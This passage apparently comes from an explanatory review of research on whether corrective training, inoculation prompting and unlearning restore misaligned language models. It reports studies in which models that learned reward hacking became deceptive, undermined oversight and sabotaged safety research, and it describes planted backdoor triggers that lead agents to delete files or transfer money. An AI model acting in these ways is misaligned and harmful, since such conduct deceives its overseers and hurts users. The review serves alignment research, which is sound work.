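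For a developer, the mixed case is probably the more dangerous one. Training sets come from many sources, and a few bad batches can get in unnoticed. If the model then passes the ordinary tests, nobody will think it needs repair. A developer who learns about the bad data could use it to choose both the tests and the repair examples. OpenAI found that secure code reversed more of the damage than health advice did, which suggests that repair examples should include good answers in the same format and on the same subject as the bad ones. However, that finding concerned how often the model wrote insecure code, not the cues in these tests.

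### Chat training that didn't carry over to agents

The most realistic evidence comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, who studied models that had learned to reward-hack on flawed coding tasks during reinforcement learning. As the models learned to cheat, they also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety research, although no one had trained them to.

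The team then gave the models standard safety training, based on human preferences and chat-like prompts. Misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but much more of it remained on tests where the model worked as an agent, using tools to carry out a task. Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70% of the earlier effect remained on some of these agent tests. That figure is a share of the misalignment present before the safety training, so it isn't comparable with the 0.41% in the insecure-code experiment, which is a share of all answers.

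The Python template is an odd way to ask about philosophy, but agentic work is an ordinary use of these models and the setting in which they had learned to cheat. The safety training covered another common use but left out agentic work. A developer could probably have guessed that this gap mattered and added agentic examples to the repair. A narrower cue, such as the fish in the recipes, would be harder to guess.

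Ordinary questions can miss this kind of damage even before anyone attempts a repair. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems and found no misaligned answers to their 44 standard questions. But the model had become more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight. A developer checking with those questions would have concluded that the model needed no repair.

### Inoculation prompting

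Since repair is unreliable in some contexts, several teams have tried to limit the damage during the harmful training. The best-known method is inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behavior or excuses it, for example by saying that cheating on this task is acceptable. The model can then learn to cheat as a way of following instructions, with less pressure to become dishonest in general. The developer removes the instruction after training.

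MacDiarmid and colleagues found that adding this instruction during training reduced misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90%, and said that Anthropic had begun to use the method in training Claude. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B. Models that learned to cheat without the instruction became broadly misaligned, while those trained with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny also mention another replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit, so whether the method works may depend on the model or the details of training.

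Removing the instruction after training is less reliable than deleting an ordinary system prompt, because the model's weights have changed and the bad behavior may now be tied to the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt describing the assistant as malicious and evil. Without that prompt, the model behaved much better than one trained on the same code in the usual way. But harmful answers came back under several innocent system prompts, including one that called the model "a maximally truth-seeking AI". One of the most effective prompts closely resembled the lines xAI blamed for Grok's posts in July 2025, which told Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. None of the innocent prompts had this effect on the original GPT-4.1.

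In one experiment, restoring the inoculation prompt produced more of the behavior than training without inoculation did. The training data included 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler's life, all in a distinctive format. Models trained on it without inoculation said their name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. Inoculation cut this to almost nothing in most training runs, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the experimenters put the inoculation prompt back. Some models also claimed to be Hitler when the system prompt gave the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked better, and only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

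A cue's wording is therefore a poor guide to whether it will bring back the suppressed behavior. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found a better guide in the model's internal activity just before it answers. The more closely a prompt reproduced the activity caused by the inoculation prompt, the more of the suppressed behavior it brought back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the cue instead of an ordinary instruction. Every related prompt in its tests still increased misalignment, and even a prompt that negated the original one often did.

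Anthropic's training differs from most of these experiments in two ways that seem to help. Its models learn from their own answers, and they write out their reasoning first. Under the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, and 11.6% of the time after training on its own. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning in the training answers lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Neither change eliminated the problem, and Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning.

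Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance, so that the developer would not need to control later training. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. Although the model came to describe reward hacking favorably and defended that view when challenged, it became more misaligned after learning to cheat than a model that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs (1 is the worst), compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

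A third approach works on the network's internals. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified features that control emergent misalignment and added a penalty whenever fine-tuning strengthened them. This cut misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of harmful data, with a small loss of performance on the fine-tuning task. When they fine-tuned for much longer, the misalignment returned, apparently through features the penalty didn't cover.

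### Planted triggers

In all these cases the cue was an accidental product of training. An attacker can also plant one deliberately, which security researchers call a backdoor. The best-known study of whether safety training removes backdoors is *Sleeper Agents*, published in 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared in the input, then do something harmful. The insecure code in Betley's experiment was adapted from their data.

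Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove the behavior with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, the trainer looks for inputs that provoke bad behavior and trains the model not to misbehave on them. The backdoors survived all three methods, according to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026). Adversarial training may have made the problem worse by teaching the models to recognize the real trigger more precisely, so that they behaved well on every input the trainers tried but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. The study did not show that such behavior always persists, and later work has had more success in removing it.

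In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They planted triggers such as a city name, a range of internet addresses or a formal writing style. Each trigger made the model, working as an agent, take a harmful action such as deleting a file or transferring money. They assumed that whoever tries to clean the model knows neither the trigger nor the harmful action, and so can't train against them directly.

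In this method, the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger and carry on with the user's task, in the hope that this will also remove the unknown backdoor. Planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones. Some of the others survived in full or in part, and in some cases the old trigger now set off the new action. Training the model to ignore the known trigger removed almost all of those that remained. Afterward, the original trigger produced its harmful action less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

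The cleanup worked better when the two triggers were of the same general type, such as two place names. In those cases, the first step always weakened or removed the original backdoor. This fits the insecure-code experiments, where repair data closer to the original bad data seemed to undo more of its effect. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can only guess at its type. These tests also judged success by the model's behavior, and Huang and colleagues still found traces of the old trigger in its middle layers.

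These results are more hopeful than those of *Sleeper Agents*, but they come from one small model, and the attacker made no special effort to help the backdoors survive. Other researchers have designed backdoors to last through several rounds of later fine-tuning. Simply planting more than one backdoor also made cleanup harder. When a model had two to four, planting a new one on top erased only about 36% of them. When Huang and colleagues revealed one of the original triggers to the defender, training the model to ignore it also disabled 52 of the 60 other backdoors they checked. A defender who didn't know the triggers for the remaining eight would have no direct way to tell that they still worked.

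## Why does training a model back leave it different from before?

Many different settings of a model's weights can pass the same tests. Corrective training usually ends at a setting close to the faulty model's, and nothing steers it toward the original weights in particular. This can happen even in a model with only two weights.

### A model with two weights

Suppose the writing school's assistant is a linear model whose input, x, consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if a student asks for comments on a story, and the second is 1 if the student mentions years of work on it. The output is the amount of flattery in the reply:

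w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The weights start at w = (0, 0), so the assistant never flatters. The school then trains it on one example, x = (1, 1) with target 1, in which a student mentions years of work, asks for comments and gets lavish praise. Each training step changes the weights by

w ← w + η (t − w·x) x

where t is the target and η is the step size. Both inputs are 1, so both weights rise equally until w = (0.5, 0.5) and the output is 1.

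When the school notices the flattery, it corrects the model on a plain request for comments, x = (1, 0) with target 0. The second input is 0, so w₂ doesn't change, and training ends at w = (0, 0.5).

| Input | Original, w = (0, 0) | After flattering example, w = (0.5, 0.5) | After correction, w = (0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): plain request | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1): years of work, no request | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
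| (1, 1): both | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the school tests only plain requests, the repair looks perfect, but the model still gives some flattery to any student who mentions years of work. The corrected model also relearns flattery faster than the original model learns it. With a step size of 0.1, each training step on the flattering example removes a fifth of the remaining error. The original model starts with an error of 1 and takes 11 steps to get below 0.1, while the corrected model starts at 0.5 and takes 8.

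Correcting the model on (1, 1), with target 0, would have lowered both weights equally and returned them to (0, 0). The correction on (1, 0) was incomplete because (1, 0) only partly overlaps with (1, 1), the example that caused the problem. Training on an input x′ changes the output for x in proportion to their overlap, x·x′. The overlap is 1 between (1, 0) and (1, 1), but 0 between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the correction could not change the output for (0, 1).

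If the school instead trained on both examples together until the model fit them, it would end at w = (0, 1), the only weights that fit both. That model never flatters in reply to a plain request but flatters fully whenever a student mentions years of work. This is a small example of conditional misalignment, and it is consistent with Dubiński and colleagues' finding that mixing bad data with good is worse than repairing the model afterward.

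*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) analyzes linear models in general. When one set of weights could fit both the old and the new examples, learning the new ones causes the least forgetting of the old ones if the two groups of examples are either as similar as possible or as different as possible. The school's two examples are between these extremes.

The toy model is much simpler than a language model, which has billions of weights and builds its own internal features instead of receiving two labeled numbers. In a language model, the overlaps between examples can change during training. A language model also has other skills to lose, while the toy model started with none. The toy model's head start in relearning is visible in its answers, because it outputs 0.5 for (1, 1). Two linear models that give the same answer to an example need the same number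 of steps to relearn it, but language models can relearn at different speeds even when their scores match, and that difference needs a further explanation.

### Forgetting without erasure

The school's correction halved the output for (1, 1), although no correction example included that input. If that output had been a useful skill, this would have been forgetting. Severe loss of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, and Roger Ratcliff in 1990, in the small neural networks of that period. Other researchers soon found that networks could relearn lost material quickly, and that even training on unrelated material could bring some of it back. *Unicycling Helps Your French* (1996) covers the second effect, and *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), by Palit, Draye and colleagues, recounts both findings.

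Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) found evidence that fine-tuning can leave old abilities in place, reported in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. In one experiment they trained a small network to count letters in a string, such as the letter a, then fine-tuned it to count only b. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more b than a, so the network could get the right answer by counting a and adding one. It then did badly at its old task, but removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old ability. Jain and colleagues call such a small, local change a wrapper around the old ability. Wrappers were most common with the low learning rates typical of fine-tuning, and a higher rate could change the underlying computation.

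Researchers also fine-tuned models that write children's stories to stop using plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. After the removal, one of the fine-tuned models wrote twists in 12% of its stories, the same rate as a control model that had never seen a story with a twist. After both were trained to write twists for 30 steps, the fine-tuned model's rate was 56% and the control's was 31%. By 3,000 steps, the control had caught up. Almost all the percentages in this test are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests very small samples, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

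*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat initially scored 100% for safety on a standard test of harmful prompts, meaning it refused every request. Fine-tuning on ten examples with instructions to be absolutely obedient lowered the score to 0%. Fine-tuning on ten more, which paired harmful requests with the original model's refusals, raised it to about 99%. The original refusal training had used far more than ten examples, so the model can't have learned to refuse from scratch the second time.

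Zheng and colleagues trained a new model on facts about 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. At each stage, they fine-tuned a copy on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The copies still scored nearly 100% after 150 steps and 96% at the end of training, so the facts were still in the weights. The model had lost its ability to use those facts to answer questions. Zheng and colleagues call this ability task alignment and the effect spurious forgetting.

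Palit and colleagues propose a mechanism based on a simplified model in which each fact has a key that represents its subject. All keys share a common part, so any two overlap by about α, the strength of that part. As in the two-weight model, training on one input moves the outputs for others in proportion to their overlap, so new facts push the internal states of all the old facts in the same direction. This common shift hides the old answers but leaves the differences between the facts mostly intact. Changes specific to each fact build up more slowly, but they do erase the old facts.

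The shift can also reverse itself. Palit and colleagues trained a network on two sets of facts and then on new facts whose answers resembled only one of those sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered although none of its facts reappeared, and then slowly declined. The recovery depends on a component that rescales the network's internal states to a fixed size. Because the size is fixed, a larger shift leaves less room for the information that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, losing that information makes its answers worse, so further training removes the shift.

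The same collapse and recovery occurred in OLMo 2 1B, a real language model, when it learned random facts about invented people. When the model instead learned new facts about real products, whose names often hint at the manufacturer, the old facts never recovered by themselves. But subtracting the strongest single direction from the change to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while subtracting a random direction of the same size did nothing.

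These findings suggest that corrective training meant to roll back an unwanted habit could hide it in the same way, and that later, unrelated training could reveal it again. None of these studies tested this for a value. The analogy between facts and values may not hold in detail, because a fact has a definite answer that an experimenter can recover, while a tendency to flatter is spread over many kinds of reply.

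### How a repair can weaken other safety behavior

A corrective fine-tune is also new training, and it can make a model forget things the developer wanted to keep. In the two-weight model, the correction lowered w₁, and any good behavior that depended on w₁ would have weakened too. Zheng and colleagues' ten examples are an extreme case because they trained the model to obey, but ordinary data can have a similar effect.

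Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on Alpaca's everyday instructions and answers. The models became less safe, although the Alpaca training did not target safety. Among models that started this second stage equally safe, those trained on more uniform refusals lost safety faster. The team compared four sets of refusals to the same requests: one fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, individually written refusals, and refusals rewritten in ten styles, including poetic and witty.

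A school that trains its assistant on frank comments could therefore weaken its refusals on topics those comments don't cover. The most direct precaution is to mix earlier safety examples, preferably varied ones, into the repair data and rerun the safety tests afterward. Freezing the lower layers of the network may also help. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented people, freezing raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, still far below the model's starting accuracy of nearly 100%. The other methods they tried without old data reached at most 22%.

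### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

The training method may also matter. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They used a Qwen model with 3 billion weights for mathematics, science questions and tool use, and another model for a robot task. They trained dozens of versions with different settings. Among versions that did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply in the mathematics experiment.

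Their explanation is that reinforcement learning works with answers the model already gives. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the model gives answer A 30% of the time, answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Rewarding both correct answers and keeping their proportions would lead to 75% A and 25% B. A supervised dataset that happened to contain only B would push the model toward 100% B. Both results are perfectly accurate, but they differ in distance from the original:

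D_KL(new ‖ old) = ln(1 / 0.4) ≈ 0.92 for the rewarded model

D_KL(new ‖ old) = ln(1 / 0.1) ≈ 2.30 for the supervised model

Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this kind of reinforcement learning ends at the closest perfect solution.

Shenfeld and colleagues also found that forgetting depended on how far the model's outputs had moved from the original's, regardless of the training method. In a small image-recognition experiment, the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. When they used supervised fine-tuning with labels chosen to keep this divergence as small as possible, the model forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning.

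Later work complicates the result. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that higher KL divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each comparison used only six fine-tuned models. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the usual penalty for drifting from the old model covers only inputs from the new task. It therefore protects old behavior only if the old and new inputs are similar.

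Part of reinforcement learning's advantage may also come from how researchers set up the comparison. In the theory in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), supervised training on new examples alone eventually removes the old behavior completely. If a fraction λ of the data is old examples, the ideal result keeps a share λ of the old behavior. The theory's reinforcement learning objective retains the old behavior because its target already includes that behavior. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) notes that such comparisons depend on the target as well as the training method.

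When a rollback uses training to repair a model, the starting model is the faulty one. A method that changes it as little as possible preserves its useful skills, but may also preserve its faults wherever the training doesn't reward the model for avoiding them. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test repairs, but if their account is right, reinforcement learning should do better on the test for lost skills and may do worse on the test for unwanted behavior in other contexts.

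### Elasticity

The studies of forgetting explain how retraining can fail to restore a model's earlier behavior. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) also propose that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behavior they learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity and divide it into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behavior, and rebound, a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to that behavior quickly when later training works against the fine-tuning.

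Their theory relies on the link between prediction and compression, since a model that predicts a text well can also compress it well. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the smaller set of alignment data and D₃ a small amount of new data. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, and let l be the size of D₃ relative to D₂. Then

dγ₂/dl = Θ( k · dγ₁/dl ), where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

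The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, new data should damage what the model learned from the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast as what it learned from pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to two springs joined end to end. The stiffer spring, which represents the larger dataset, stretches much less when the pair is pulled.

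To test resistance, they saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each to imitate answers from another. Imitating an earlier checkpoint produced a lower training loss than imitating a later one in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny. To test rebound, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behavior and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of bad behavior. Models with more good training behaved better before the bad training, but they got worse faster and ended up worse. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in versions of a small model pretrained on more text.

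The theory assumes the model learned all its data together, while developers train in sequence. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation. And the spring comparison fits one of their own results poorly. More alignment data should make the weaker spring stiffer, so the model should lose less when it is later trained on bad data. But the models with more good training lost more. Ji and colleagues say this happened because those models had moved further from their pretrained state.

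Elasticity would help explain why a few hundred good examples can repair a model damaged by thousands of bad ones. It would also explain why safety training is fragile, since safety training, like the damaging examples, is a small addition to pretraining. But elasticity pulls a model toward its state before safety training, while a developer repairing a chat model wants the version from just before the fault, with its safety training.

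### A residue that grows with the first training

Huang and colleagues describe the same rebound as the result of two forces, and predict that some of the first training survives it. Let S be the probability that a model gives a good answer, by whatever standard the researcher has chosen. In the simplest case, with one-word answers and no influence between different words, a small training step changes S in proportion to

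S(1 − S) · (F_rebound + F_drive)

F_rebound = −S Σ aᵢ² + (1 − S) Σ bⱼ²

F_drive = Σ pᵢaᵢ − Σ pⱼbⱼ

Here aᵢ is the probability of a particular good answer when the model gives a good one, bⱼ is the corresponding probability for bad answers, and p is the probability of each answer in the new training data.

The rebound force depends only on the model's current answers. If a model refuses 90% of the time and always uses the same sentence, then Σ aᵢ² = 1 and the first term is −0.9. If it has ten equally likely refusals, Σ aᵢ² = 0.1 and the term is −0.09. Safety training should therefore be less durable when its data is uniform, as the experiment with poetic and witty refusals suggested. When a model mostly behaves badly, the second term dominates and pushes it back toward good behavior, so harmful fine-tunes should be unstable too.

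The driving force comes from the new data and is stronger when those data resemble answers the model already favors. A repaired model can therefore keep effects of its earlier training that don't show up in S. Suppose the school's repaired assistant flatters as rarely as it did originally, but when it does, it uses phrases from the conversations that students rated highly. S is back to normal, but the distribution of flattering answers, bⱼ, is not. New flattering examples would match those phrases, so they would push the assistant back toward flattery faster than they would have pushed the original.

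Huang and colleagues tested this in three stages, with 8,192 examples available for each. In the first stage they trained a model toward some behavior, and in the second they trained it the opposite way. They then chose the checkpoint from the second stage whose score was closest to the model's score before the first stage. For safety and for the tone of movie reviews, the scores had to match within 0.005. For emergent misalignment the margin was 0.03, because that test had only 44 prompts. In the third stage they repeated the original training.

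The models were base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, with only brief training in following instructions. The team left Qwen out of the safety tests because its base version already showed safety training. In every setting, a model that had spent longer in the first stage learned faster in the third, despite the matched scores. Huang and colleagues call this the rehearsal priming effect. After a repair of emergent misalignment, a few steps of harmful training brought the harmful behavior back.

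They also looked for the residue directly in Gemma-2-2B by measuring the probability the model assigned to the first-stage data after the second stage. The table shows the increase in a typical token's probability over the base model, calculated from their figures, averaged over three runs.

| First-stage data | 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 26% | 31% | 36% | 40% |
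| Positive movie reviews | 11% | 12% | 13% | 14% |
| Negative movie reviews | 13% | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| Harmful advice | 18% | 15% | 25% | 20% |

The residue grew with the length of the first stage, except for harmful advice, where the pattern was noisy. But most of it was already present after 128 steps, and some of that probably comes from the second stage. A model trained on negative reviews also learns how movie reviews sound in general, which makes positive reviews more probable, and the base model had no such training. A better control would be a model trained on similar text without the behavior, as in Zhou's experiment with invented facts. The increase with first-stage length is therefore stronger evidence than the size of any one figure.

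The theory covers supervised fine-tuning with limited data, and it assumes that examples influence one another in roughly the same pattern throughout training. Huang and colleagues don't know whether it holds at the scale of commercial training, and they leave reinforcement learning for later work. They also couldn't measure the two forces in a real language model, so the experiments show only that models behave as the theory predicts.

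### Behavior that recovers while the weights do not

A more direct check is to make a known change to the weights, train the behavior back, and see whether the change is still there. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, did this with five chat models of 3 to 14 billion weights. Earlier research had found that a model's refusals depend largely on one direction, d, in its internal activity. An edit to the weights can prevent the network from writing anything in that direction:

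W′ = W − d dᵀW

Two of the models received a milder edit that weakens the direction without removing it. On average, the edits cut refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 6%.

Glass and colleagues then fine-tuned the edited models on ordinary questions and answers, about 0.1% of which happened to be refusals. The average refusal rate rose to 61%, which undid 69% of the edit's effect. One model, SOLAR-10.7B, refused slightly more often than it had before the edit. The same fine-tuning raised refusals in unedited models only from 90% to 94%, so the recovery was not just a general increase in caution.

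Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run. It changed the weights along d 2.9 times as much as along a random direction, but this change did not restore them. The mean cosine similarity between the change and the original weights along d was 0.071, where 1 would mean the change pointed straight back toward the original pattern and 0 would mean it was at right angles to it. Models whose refusals recovered more did not show significantly more reversal of the edit.

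The models must therefore have produced refusals in some other way. Glass and colleagues suggest that the models may have used parts of the network that could already support refusal, but they didn't identify the new mechanism. They also didn't test whether the same edit would still suppress refusals in the repaired models. If it wouldn't, a developer who checked only the direction d would misjudge how the repaired model refuses.

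Reinforcement learning from a reward model did much less to reverse the edit, which kept 98% of its effect. The average refusal rate was 7%. Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the two methods because the methods used different data and settings. Still, Shenfeld and colleagues' account may explain the weak result, because a model that almost never refuses produces few refusals for reinforcement learning to reward. If so, reinforcement learning may be a poor way to restore a good behavior that has become rare.

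### Where the explanations agree and conflict

In all of these accounts, a model's behavior can return to what it was before even though its weights do not. This happens in the two-weight model because the correction never changed w₂, and in the edited chat models by some means that bypassed the edit. Shenfeld and colleagues similarly found that the distance between two sets of weights predicted forgetting poorly. So a small change in the weights after a repair is weak evidence that behavior has changed little, and a large change doesn't prove that the repair failed.

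Ji and colleagues expect a model to approach its pretrained behavior when training reverses. Huang and colleagues found that models with matching scores still differed according to their training history, even on a measure closely related to the one elasticity theory uses. Huang and colleagues regard the two findings as compatible, and they can be if a model returns most of the way but not completely. But elasticity alone doesn't predict the remaining difference or explain why longer training would enlarge it.

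The two papers also give different advice about making a repair last. In Ji and colleagues' formula, durability depends on the amount of alignment data relative to pretraining data. Huang and colleagues emphasize variety. On their account, 10,000 copies of one refusal would protect a model less than a smaller, more diverse set. Ji and colleagues varied the amount of data in their experiments, while Huang and colleagues varied its diversity. An experiment that varied both independently, then applied the same harmful fine-tune to every model, could show which matters more.

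## Can unlearning remove a value-relevant behavior from the weights?

Corrective training shows a model what it should do, while unlearning trains it against a forget set, a collection of examples of what it should no longer know or do. Unlearning usually removes the unwanted material from a model's answers, but in most experiments a little retraining brought much of it back. Only a few newer methods have resisted retraining well, mostly in tests on facts or on small models.

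### What complete removal would mean

The strict goal of unlearning is a model that could have come from training without the forget set. Retraining a large language model for comparison costs too much, so most studies rely on test scores.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal for a single fact. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterward. Removal is complete if

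I( U(θ), Y ) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If the true date had been 1949, complete unlearning would have produced the same weights, apart from the ordinary randomness of training.

To adapt the definition to a value, let Y record whether the writing school's students gave higher ratings to flattering comments or to frank ones. After complete removal, nobody could tell from the weights which kind the students had preferred, or that the model's training had favored flattery. The weights would still encode what flattery is, because the model was also trained on novels.

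### What the training objectives leave open

Gradient ascent, the simplest method, runs ordinary training in reverse. With x for a prompt, y for the unwanted reply and p_θ(y | x) for the reply's probability, it minimizes

L_GA = E[ log p_θ(y | x) ]

This loss has no lowest value, since the logarithm of the reply's probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training therefore keeps lowering that probability after the model has stopped giving the reply, which damages the model's other abilities. Developers often add a second term that preserves performance on a retain set, a sample of material the model should keep, but they still have to decide when to stop training.

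Negative preference optimization, or NPO, slows down by itself. It compares the reply's current probability with its probability under the original model, p_ref:

r = log( p_θ(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) )

L_NPO = −(2/β) E[ log σ(−βr) ]

σ is the function that reward modeling used to turn score differences into probabilities, and β is a setting. Differentiating the loss shows that each step is 2σ(βr) times as strong as a step of gradient ascent. If β is 1, this factor starts at 1 and falls to about 0.18 when the reply is a tenth as likely as originally, and to about 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely.

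Representation misdirection, or RMU, works on the model's internal activity instead of its replies. For each token t in the forget set, let h(t) be the activity at a chosen layer. Training minimizes

L_RMU = E[ Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖² ]

where u is a random direction and c sets its size. Another term keeps the activity on other text close to the original. The model then processes the forbidden topic as something like noise.

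None of these losses specifies what the model should do instead. Gradient ascent and NPO make one reply less likely, and its probability moves to replies that were already nearly as likely. If the writing school trained its assistant never to tell students that a draft is ready to publish, the assistant might start telling them that it is almost ready. RMU doesn't specify any output.

The losses also don't determine how the weights produce the new behavior. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of answers that a model was supposed to forget. After unlearning, the neurons that lowered the probability had gained more influence than the neurons that raised it had lost. Much of the original knowledge was apparently still in the weights but suppressed.

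### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Retraining a model on facts it was supposed to forget may simply teach it those facts again, so testing it on them can't show whether they were still in the weights. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by choosing facts that reveal almost nothing about each other, such as the years of unconnected events in the 20th century. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them (628 questions), and tested it on the remaining 157. Any improvement on those 157 had to come from information still in the weights.

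The experiments tested gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers, and included only models that had lost little of their other knowledge. With each method, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining. The share of knowledge recovered is somewhat lower, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice questions. For instance, if a model first scored 60% on four-option questions, 88% of that is 52.8%, which is about 79% of the way from the 25% expected from guessing back to the original score.

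Yang and colleagues found the same weakness when a smaller Llama model unlearned facts about celebrities. After gradient ascent, the model got none of the forgotten facts right. Retraining on a tenth of them raised accuracy on the rest to 68%, compared with 18% for a model unlearned with NPO. They also trained the models on 1,000 everyday instructions unrelated to the forgotten facts, which raised accuracy to between 14% and 33%. This is weaker evidence of recovery, because guessing would score about 33%. Their own method, which penalizes the growth of opposing neurons, kept accuracy below 15% in all three tests on this model.

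Deeb and Roger's results also suggest that unlearning is more durable for facts a model learned in an extra round of fine-tuning than for facts from pretraining. This is mildly encouraging for someone who wants to undo a recent fine-tune, though restoring a saved checkpoint would still be better.

### Four kinds of forgetting

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) classify unlearning by whether the model also loses what it should have kept, which they call catastrophic forgetting, and whether relearning restores what it lost. They limited relearning to brief retraining on no more data than the forget set contained. The examples in the table show the accuracy of Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, before unlearning, after unlearning, and after relearning.

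| Kind of forgetting | Example | Forgotten texts | Texts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, not catastrophic | RMU with small training steps | 78.9% → 48.9% → 79.8% | 65.5% → 58.6% → 64.6% |
| Reversible, catastrophic | 100 rounds of gradient ascent with small steps | 78.9% → 16.8% → 80.8% | 65.5% → 14.4% → 65.2% |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | The same with steps ten times as large | 78.9% → 0% → 2.1% | 65.5% → 0% → 1.8% |
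| Apparently irreversible, not catastrophic | Gradient ascent limited to the most influential weights | 78.9% → 37.8% → 46.9% | 65.5% → 55.9% → 58.3% |

A developer wants the last kind, but the example is weaker than its label suggests. The model still lost almost ten points on texts it should have kept. The relearning data also came only from the retain set and was half the size used in a full test. Xu and colleagues never saw this kind of forgetting in their main experiments, which allowed relearning on the forgotten texts themselves.

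They also measured how much data relearning takes. In this experiment, 100 rounds of gradient ascent had reduced accuracy on the forgotten texts from 78.9% to zero.

| Relearning data, as a share of the forget set's size | Forgotten texts | Texts to keep | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

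Some of the striking recovery from unrelated text was probably a return of ordinary language ability, because the unlearning had badly damaged the model in general. Xu and colleagues also compared the results with the original model rather than with one trained without the forgotten texts, which might also have scored well above zero. Deeb and Roger's design provides better evidence that particular information survived.

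### Methods that resist relearning better

*Why does training a model back leave it different from before?* described how traces in the weights speed relearning. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a more specific account for unlearning. A model's internal activity on the forget set varies a lot along a few directions and only slightly along many others. Common methods mostly change the activity along the strong directions, and retraining on similar data reverses those changes first. In their simplified theory, the share of the change that T steps of retraining reverse along a direction with variance v is about

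1 − exp(−cvT)

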